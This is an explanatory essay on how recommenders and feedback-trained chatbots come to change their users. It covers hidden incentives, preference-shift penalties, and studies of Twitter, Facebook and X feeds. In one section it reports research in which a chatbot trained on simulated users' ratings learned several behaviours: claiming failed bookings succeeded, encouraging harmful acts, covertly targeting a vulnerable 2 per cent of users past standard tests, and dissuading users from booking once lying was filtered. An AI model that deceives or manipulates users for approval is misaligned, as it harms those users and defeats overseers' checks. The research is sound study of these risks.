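*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why rewarding a recommender only for the next click may not be enough to keep it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. A news recommender could cause it by changing what its readers like, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict.

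Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the click example, an incentive to change the user is present when performance is measured over 30 items, but it is hidden from the next-click system.

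They used a game to test whether a short horizon keeps such an incentive hidden. In the game, a learner plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains an extra point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round's points should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many copies of a learner in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and randomly changes their settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still trained only on the current round's reward. Learners that happened to cooperate were more likely to be benefiting from their own previous move when the outer loop compared scores, so it tended to copy them.

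Even without an outer loop, a Q-learner with γ set to 0 cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of the times it cooperated, it had also cooperated on the move before. It therefore credited its current move with points that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news recommender with simulated users. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, and caused less below that. Users shifted in every version because the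 researchers had built the shifts in, so the result concerns only how much population-based training added.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any benefit from its changes goes to another learner. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Companies have outer loops too. Carroll and colleagues point out that engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust short-term systems, and that this process may favour whichever long-term strategies bring in the most profit. Suppose engineers compare two next-click recommenders for a month, and one has a fault that makes it overestimate the appeal of provocative items, so it shows each new user three of them before the fault corrects itself. With the numbers from the click example, it gets 22.5 clicks per user over 30 items instead of 15, so the engineers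 keep it. The month-long comparison rewarded the recommender that had changed its users, even though neither recommender planned ahead.

Ordinary retraining can make a change last without selecting for it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a paper on a field experiment, describes how a temporary boost to one kind of content can lead a system to recommend more of it after the boost ends, if the platform includes users' responses to the boosted content in its next update. This may improve the recommendations if the system had previously underestimated how much people liked that content.

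### Chatbots that learn from users' approval

Language models can also learn from the people they influence, for example when a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and repeatedly trained it to produce more of the replies that these users rated highly.

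Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of getting good ratings. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. It encouraged people who wanted support for drug use or violence, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This last case is closest to the click example, because the model earned a better rating by first changing what the user did.

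Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting susceptible, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it.

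The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

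All this happened with a horizon of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get noticeably worse. Manipulation therefore doesn't require a long horizon if the system can mislead a user into approving straight away. A long horizon matters more when the system has to give up some approval now to get more later.

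Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of these ratings were unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people rating chatbots this way would be enough to produce these effects. They also cite a study with real participants by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on evaluators' feedback had similar effects in lower-stakes situations.

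The concern has since extended to chatbots that adapt to each user over a long period. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such adaptation but warns that it could lead to "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a person's preferences towards what is commercially or politically useful and then appears only to serve those preferences. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

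### What companies now reward

Large recommenders have mostly optimised users' immediate responses. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still common, and that few companies had managed to use reinforcement learning (training on accumulated reward, as in Q-learning) on their largest systems. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) also says that recommenders commonly show whatever a user is most likely to engage with briefly. YouTube is the best-documented exception, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case. But in the YouTube system that researchers described in 2019, reinforcement learning only helped to nominate videos, and a separate model ranked them.

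More recent systems do reward later behaviour, over periods from a single session to weeks. Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest trained a Q-learning system on whole sessions and tested it on a video platform. Users watched 15.81 per cent more videos for longer than ten seconds than with a next-step model. The system learned from simulated users whose underlying interests stayed fixed throughout a session, so it couldn't have learned in the simulator to change them. It could still have learned which sequences of videos put people in the mood to keep watching, because the simulated users' responses depended partly on recent videos.

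By 2026, Pinterest had built rewards for later engagement into its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain how the company chose them. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that predicted at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of these people became that active. Saving pins and moving from one pin to related ones were among the best predictors, while skimming a lot of content was a poor one. One of the new rewards adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during a session, giving less weight to later ones. Another penalises pins that people open and almost immediately abandon.

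These rewards give the recommender credit for what a person does after seeing a pin, the kind of path that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. But a person who sees a pin for a kitchen shelf may go on to make ten saves simply because they are renovating a kitchen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking deeper engagement to longer sessions and faster returns is observational, so it doesn't establish causation.

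Pinterest had also tested a model that learned from whether people came back to pins. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that the number of active users rose by about 0.1 per cent in a two-month experiment with about 12 million users in each group. Researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of relationships between viewers and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent on the company's short-video feed. Kuaishou considers even this small gain in retention important because it has so many users.

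Kuaishou has also tested retention-based training in its search service. Past records can't show whether a user would have returned if she had seen different results, so *SaFRO* (2026) uses a simulator that predicts whether she will return the next day. A strategy may do well in the simulator only because it exploits the simulator's mistakes, which is one reason the researchers also ran live tests.

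In *Impatient Bandits*, the long-term reward is a listening habit. One model predicts whether a listener will try a podcast or playlist, and another predicts how strong a habit she will form of listening to it. Forming a habit is a change in the user, and the designers aim for it openly. Many listeners would be grateful for a podcast they return to every week, so optimizing for the long term doesn't by itself make the system objectionable.

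Some companies train recommenders on what users say as well as what they do. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a live test of a recommender that learned from satisfaction surveys. Both reported satisfaction and watch time rose. A survey can show that a user kept watching but regretted it. But training on surveys doesn't remove the incentive to change users, because a system could also raise its score by making them easier to satisfy.

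### Telling an incentive from its effects

These publications show that some companies reward recommenders for behaviour the recommenders can influence, but they don't show that any of the systems gets its results by changing what people want. A rise in weekly retention could mean that users have found more videos they like, or that they have become more dependent on the app.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a stricter test. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system would gain by affecting the user's interests. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training with recommendations that had no effect on those interests. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching that effect off and training the system again. This isn't possible with real people, but engineers could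 train a second recommender on simulated users whose interests never change and check where the two systems' recommendations differ.

If a recommender kept showing some users items it predicted they would ignore, it might be changing them or testing whether they had tastes it hadn't detected. The simulated recommender did both, one after the other. To tell which, engineers could withhold those items from a random group of users and check whether the others later clicked more on things that both groups had previously ignored. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that recommenders on real platforms already change people to make them more predictable, but showing this would take evidence of this kind, not just a diagram or a simulation.

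## When a change in the user counts against the recommender

Every recommender changes its users somewhat, and many of these changes are harmless, so anyone who accuses a recommender of manipulation needs a standard for deciding which changes are objectionable.

How much of a change in a user's viewing counts against the recommender depends on what we compare the viewing with. Suppose Nina joins a video site in January, when politics makes up 30 per cent of what she watches. By June it makes up 60 per cent. With a chronological feed, it would have reached 40 per cent. When the site asks her in June, she says 55 per cent would be about right.

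| Standard | What we compare the 60 per cent with | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant change from the starting point | 30 per cent, her share in January | 30 points |
| Departure from how she would have changed without the system | 40 per cent, her share with a chronological feed | 20 points |
| Change that she does not endorse | 55 per cent, the share she says is right | 5 points |
| Change in a state marked off limits | Nothing, since what matters is whether the system stood to gain by changing her | No figure |

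A regulator that tolerated shifts of up to 10 points would pass the site if judging by Nina's own answer, but fail it if judging by her viewing in January or by the chronological feed.

### People learn

The easiest comparison is between users now and users when they started, because the site needs only its own records. But a large change shouldn't by itself count against the system that caused it, since a good language course also changes its users a lot.

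A system that tried to keep its users as they were could also harm them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences that a user, Charlie, has at the outset. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot on his latest preferences might not help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

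A system judged by what its user wanted at the start can still change those wants, because serving a person's original wishes can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and finds that he hates it, but by the standard of his original wishes, the assistant should keep him writing.

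### Compared with what?

If we compare Nina with how she would have changed anyway, we can allow for elections, friends and growing older. The 2024 paper defines influence in this way. Let θₜ stand for everything about a person at time t that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. A system influences her if

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | the system acts) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | the system does nothing),

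where H is the number of steps. In other words, her likely path differs from the one she would have taken if the system had done nothing.

For a video site, "nothing" could mean a chronological feed, a random selection or no site at all, and none of these is obviously the right choice. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and a news channel may post twenty times a day while a potter posts once a week. Nina's share of politics would have risen by 10 points with that feed, but the feed itself might have caused part of the rise. Without a video site, she might have spent her evenings with friends who never discuss politics.

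Even if we could agree on the baseline, keeping to it might not be good for the user. If a man's friends are drawing him into a conspiracy theory, a recommender that got him interested in something else would be moving him off his natural path, and he would probably be better off. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that has to keep users on this path can't help them do better than they would have done without it.

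### Forecasting a change from the logs

To apply either comparison, a company has to know how its recommender will change people, preferably before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to forecast these changes and train the recommender to avoid causing the suspicious ones.

The site's logs record what it showed people and what they chose, but not what they wanted. To get from choices to preferences, the researchers assume a formula for how people choose. They represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x, and the item's value to her is the product u·x. The probability that she chooses an item is proportional to

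(how common such items are on the page) × exp(β u·x),

where β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. Suppose β is 1 and the page has equal numbers of political and cooking videos. If Nina values both equally, she picks politics half the time. If politics is worth 1 to her and cooking 0, she picks it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent.

The first factor alone could explain a change like Nina's. If the site offered her 30 per cent politics in January and 60 per cent in June, and she valued all videos equally throughout, the share of politics in her viewing would have doubled without any change in what she wanted. So the shares alone don't show that the recommender changed her preferences.

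The researchers then train a neural network on the logs. The network uses the pages a user has seen and the choices she has made to estimate her preferences at the next step. The formula converts this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the logs. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers start from a user's real history and have the new recommender pick a page. The model simulates her choice, the researchers add the page and the choice to her history, and the process repeats. Averaging over many runs shows how her preferences are likely to change.

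The forecast doesn't show which changes are acceptable. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), introduced the "safe policy". A policy is a rule for choosing what to show, and a safe one marks out a region within which the researchers trust the system's behaviour. The 2022 paper uses the term "safe shifts" instead and tries two candidates. One is no change from the user's initial preferences, which the researchers admit is very crude. The other is a "natural" shift, ideally the way a user's preferences would change if they could take in everything on the site and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the researchers use the way preferences would change with a recommender that shows a random selection. A random selection differs from the chronological feed in Nina's example and has its own bias, towards whatever people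 upload most.

Carroll and colleagues measure distance from a safe shift by the value of the chosen items to the user, not by shares of viewing. They take the items' value to her as she is now and subtract the value they would have had for her if she had followed the safe path. If Nina gets a value of 0.8 from a video that would have been worth only 0.1 to her in January, the distance for that video is 0.7.

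They use these distances to penalise the recommender in training. At each step, the penalised objective comes to

u·x + ν₁ (u₀·x) + ν₂ (u_random·x),

where u is what the user wants now, u₀ is what she wanted at the start, and u_random is what she would have wanted after a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two alternative versions of her count. Suppose that one video is worth 0.8 to Nina now, 0.1 to Nina in January and 0.3 to Nina after a random feed, while another is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. A recommender trained only for engagement prefers the first. With all three weighted equally, as in the experiments, the totals are 1.2 and 1.6, so the penalised recommender prefers the second.

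The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and nearly all users started at around 130 degrees. Preferences tended to drift towards ones that were easy to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged in three ways.

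| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by drawing users into one region of the circle, where they chose things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe paths, but engagement fell by almost 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though few companies would. The loss is about 8 per cent when compared with the next-step recommender without a penalty, which is closer to what most platforms have used.

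A recommender trained to please three versions of a user unsurprisingly pleases all three. In a harder test, the recommender learns from the forecasting model without learning from the users themselves. There, the penalised system scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The forecasting model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two systems correctly but put the unpenalised system at more than twice its actual score.

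The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Someone also has to supply the formula for how people choose, although a moderately wrong formula did little harm in their tests. The penalty doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation, since a listener who comes to love difficult jazz has moved away from her earlier preferences too.

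### States the system may not use

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach, which depends on why the user changed. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to say what the system should be rewarded for doing to it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a video site to rank them from best to worst, and many would object if it tried.

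Their method builds on the causal diagrams that show when a system can raise its reward by changing its user's opinions. It removes from the reward any gain that comes through the delicate state, here the user's politics. To score a recommendation, designers calculate the reward it would bring if the user's politics had developed as they would have under some default, such as a random recommender. The system may still change her politics, but the change doesn't add to its reward.

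Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short one earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and calculate the rewards as though the person had never moved, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person happens to fall in, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the change even though it has no reason to cause it.

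By this standard, Nina's 30-point rise might not count against the site. If the recommender showed her political videos because she was likely to watch them that day, and she grew more interested as a side effect, it did not use her growing interest as a means. A recommender that gained by making her a more predictable viewer would fail the standard, even if it moved her by only 2 points. This standard fits the ordinary idea that manipulators use people better than any measure of distance does.

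The method protects users only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. A user who gets most of her news from one feed may be less protected.

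They also tried the method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, in which seeing a topic always makes users more interested in it. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' interests and barely affected accuracy. But it didn't stop the drift, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

Someone also has to decide which states are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues treated the simulated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, reasoning that a company may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. A person who wants to spend less time online might make the opposite choice. She may not care whether the site gets her interested in chess or gardening, but may object strongly if it gets her to open the app thirty times a day.

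### When the influence produces the approval

The remaining standard lets the user decide whether the change counts against the recommender. If the jazz listener is glad her taste has changed, a difference from her old taste, or from the taste a random feed would have given her, doesn't seem a good reason to object. Nina wants 55 per cent politics and gets 60, so by her own standard the recommender has overshot only slightly.

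But the recommendations may have caused her approval. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request. She ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and being sincerely satisfied. Judged only by her view at that point, the assistant has done nothing wrong, though she might have been horrified if someone had described the outcome to her at the start.

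In another example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories and turn him into a believer. Bob initially wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believes, he would always want to see it, even if he were to lose his belief. The first exposure scores minus 100 points by his original preferences, but each later one scores plus 100 by his new ones. If each moment is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, the system's total is positive from the third exposure onwards. No way of treating him is best by both sets of preferences, and the paper calls such cases "normatively ambiguous".

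The scores alone don't justify siding with the original Bob, even though that seems obviously right. Suppose the system instead gets him to practise the piano, which he hates at first and comes to love. The scores could be the same, yet most people would side with the later Bob. Which Bob we side with depends on what we think about conspiracy theories and pianos, or about how the system changed his mind.

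Asking people both before and after a change at least separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

| Would have approved beforehand | Approves afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A student learns the language she signed up to learn |
| No | No | A man who never wanted to watch videos late at night now does so and regrets it |
| Yes | No | The would-be poet gets his wish and hates it |
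| No | Yes | Bob becomes a believer, or a pianist |

Nina might belong in the last row. If the site had asked her in January how much politics she wanted to be watching by June, she might have said 35 per cent. The recommender would then be 25 points over her January answer and 5 points over her June answer. Neither answer automatically deserves priority, because in January she knew less about politics, and by June the recommender had had five months to influence her.

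Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which evaluation a system should try to satisfy. The options include the user's evaluation at the start, at the end, at each moment, and as it would have been without the system. None of the rules works in every example. Each either rewards influence that seems objectionable or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. The rule that counts only the final evaluation gives the system the most freedom, since it can do anything to a user who will approve in the end. They think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them, resembles this rule and may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

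Their most cautious proposal requires that every version of the user whom the system could bring about be at least as well served as if the system did nothing:

EUθ(system) ≥ EUθ(no action), for every reachable θ.

Here EUθ is the total value that version θ of the user would expect from the system's behaviour. If the site stopped showing Nina videos she had already seen, every version of her would probably be pleased. Doubling the politics in her feed would pass the test only if Nina as she was in January also preferred that to the site doing nothing.

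In Bob's case, the system passes only if it does nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the rule also gives a veto to the people Bob could become. A short course on checking sources might do him a lot of good, but the system isn't allowed to offer it if the believer he could become would object. Because the rule blocks much good influence along with the bad, teachers couldn't do their jobs if they had to follow it.

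### Wanting to want something

These formal models describe what a person wants at each stage, but they cannot directly represent a second-order preference, such as a wish by Nina to enjoy political quarrels less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. People live authentically, in one sense, when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she had the courage to paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every morning, but she doesn't endorse that desire. Authenticity also requires people to understand themselves well enough to know which desires they endorse.

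Brown argues that current recommenders pull people away from their second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour such as clicks and watch time. As with Ana's furious reply to the jibe, this behaviour doesn't show what the user thought of what he saw. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it or hated it, or his wife may have started talking to him while it played. Brown borrows the point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that we can't work out people's preferences just by watching what they choose. If we see a smoker light a cigarette, we can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

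Brown is right about the twelve seconds, but goes too far in concluding that second-order desires can't be inferred from behaviour at all. A smoker who also buys nicotine patches has given a fairly clear sign of what he wants to want. A user who sets a time limit, deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday has told the company something about her second-order desires. Companies could look for such signs, though they earn more when users reinstall the app than when they delete it. The charge is stronger as a complaint about which behaviour companies choose to count.

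Influence can also change second-order desires, so they shouldn't be treated as fixed. Brown accepts that people partly construct them, often in conversation with others. The lawyer may have discovered that she wanted to paint only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. If a colleague's question can do that, six months of videos can too. The woman with the soothing assistant may have lost both her wish for salad and her wish to be someone who wants salad.

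Brown does not think all such influence is bad. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". This was a large change from where she started, and nobody had asked her in advance. But she reflected on what she saw and drew her own conclusion, which is very different from what happened to Bob.

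Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from what a recommender shows them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back contact with her family. The system actually chose the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She may endorse the change in her life, but her endorsement is based on a mistake about why she saw those posts.

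Brown's remedy is to make recommenders controllable and explainable. Users could choose between feeds from independent companies or universities, an arrangement Francis Fukuyama calls "middleware", or tell a chatbot what they would like to see. The system would also explain phrases such as "users like you", so that Farah could find out that her address mattered more than her behaviour. Engineers don't yet know how to produce such explanations for the most complex recommenders.

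Many users also ignore the controls they already have. Brown replies that this finding concerns buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", and that people may take more interest in better controls. Giving users control could also reduce discovery. House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist, so a system that relied on her instructions would not have shown her one. Brown suggests that the system could tell users which group's tastes theirs resemble and ask whether they want to see more. That would keep some of the surprise, but many people would not welcome a question about their sexuality, particularly on a shared screen.

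### Asking people what they want

Surveys are a more modest remedy, and some companies already use them. A site could ask Nina every few months how much politics she would like to see and adjust its ranking to match. According to Brown, how well this works depends on whether the site asks the right questions, how often people answer, and how much the answers affect the ranking. If the site gave Nina's stated ideal a tiny weight compared with watch time, it would know what she wanted but barely change what it showed her.

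By the time Nina answers, though, the recommender may have changed what she considers ideal. The site could reduce this problem by asking her when she joins and keeping the answer. If her answer later rose from 35 to 55 per cent, the company would at least know its target had changed, and could show her both answers and ask which she stood by.

The site could also use a chronological feed as a baseline for the survey. Suppose it gives that feed to a random half of its new users and asks all the new users in June what share of their feed they would like to be politics. If the average answer is 40 per cent with the chronological feed and 55 per cent with the recommender, the recommender has raised people's stated ideal by 15 points relative to the chronological feed. A gap of 5 points between what people watch and what they say they want would then be much less reassuring.

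The 15 points would not show that the change was bad, since the recommender might have introduced people to excellent documentaries. The site could find out more by telling them how it had chosen their videos and asking again. If Nina still wanted 55 per cent after learning that the site had favoured politics because politics kept her watching, her answer would deserve more weight than the one she gave before she knew.

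## What studies of real platforms show

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claims that recommenders have already changed their users on a vast scale. He argues that an algorithm trained to get clicks does best by making people more predictable. Because people with extreme political views are easier to predict, he says, the algorithm learns to make its users more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

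Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that learned to polarise simulated users. This shows that a system could learn to do this, but not that recommenders on real platforms already do. Changing someone's politics is hard, and the extra clicks might be negligible compared with those a platform gets by showing people what they already like. People's behaviour can also change without any change in what they want. For example, someone who already loves gardening will click on more gardening videos after discovering a gardening channel through YouTube.

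Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a 2021 discussion on the Alignment Forum that he had gone through several widely read arguments that recommenders do serious harm and found them weak. One came from an interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has had bad effects without a recommender, which suggests that recommenders may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and treated this as support for his case. People who study recommenders tend to worry about them, but Shah gave this little weight because he suspected that the same weak arguments had drawn them to the subject.

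A commenter replied that companies invest billions in training systems to keep people on their platforms for as long as possible, and that these systems plausibly choose much of what people in developed countries see. Shah answered that this justified considering the hypothesis but not believing it, and that the data he had seen didn't favour it.

The two positions are compatible, because they concern different decisions. A modest chance of harming billions of people justifies paying for research and choosing a safer ranking if it costs little. It doesn't justify telling a particular company that it manipulates its users. That charge needs evidence that:

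- the ranking changes what people see;
- what they see changes what they believe, feel, want or do;
- the system shows it to them because that change raises its reward; and
- the ranking deceives people or hides something from them.

Klenk's definition of manipulation doesn't require concealment. Graff would blame a company for a predictable risk to autonomy whether or not its system gained from it. Russell's claim doesn't require concealment either, but it does depend on what the system gains.

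### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some of them may have been looking for extreme videos. Before these studies, critics often said that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such videos step by step. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, cite this history as a reason to separate the effect of a ranking from users' own choices.

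The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order. They judged what each tweet expressed and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small.

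| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with a chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

This is good evidence that the ranking changed what people saw, and Ana's feed, with the political jibe at the top, is a fair example of the result. The last row is also relevant to the charge of deception, because a user who assumed Twitter was selecting the political tweets she would most like to see was wrong on average, though only slightly.

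Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better.

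The evidence that the tweets changed anyone is weaker. Participants reported how they felt about their opponents straight after reading each tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. If it had already led someone to follow angrier accounts, comparing the two feeds would underestimate its effect.

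Other researchers audit feeds without recruiting users. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used automated accounts that logged in to Twitter twice a day for three weeks around the 2022 US midterm elections and saved the first 50 tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds. This method can show what a ranking selects, but not whether it changes people's opinions, because the accounts are automated.

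### Switching the algorithm off

To find out whether a ranking changes people, researchers have to assign them to different feeds and wait. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed.

Users with a chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, since a company could reasonably say that its algorithm protects people from unreliable sources.

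The researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party). Related experiments with Meta, which removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, found no significant effect either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, draws the natural conclusion that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

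### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests this conclusion was premature. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could study what happened when people started using the algorithm as well as when they stopped.

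The table compares people who switched with people who didn't, again in standard deviations. Only the first four figures in the middle column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
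| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed are part of the explanation. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from about 27 to 11 per cent. Some people who had switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. These users' chronological feeds would then have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what had influenced them stayed in their feeds.

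The same thing could happen to Nina, who watched more politics after joining a video site. If she subscribed to several political channels between January and June, switching her to a chronological feed in July would not undo the recommender's influence. Researchers would find little change and might wrongly conclude that the recommender had never affected her.

The result is less certain than its precise figures make it seem. Only about 1,200 people in the main sample had started on the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it, they may have reacted differently from other users. Giving more weight to participants who resembled the other group in age, education and similar characteristics didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

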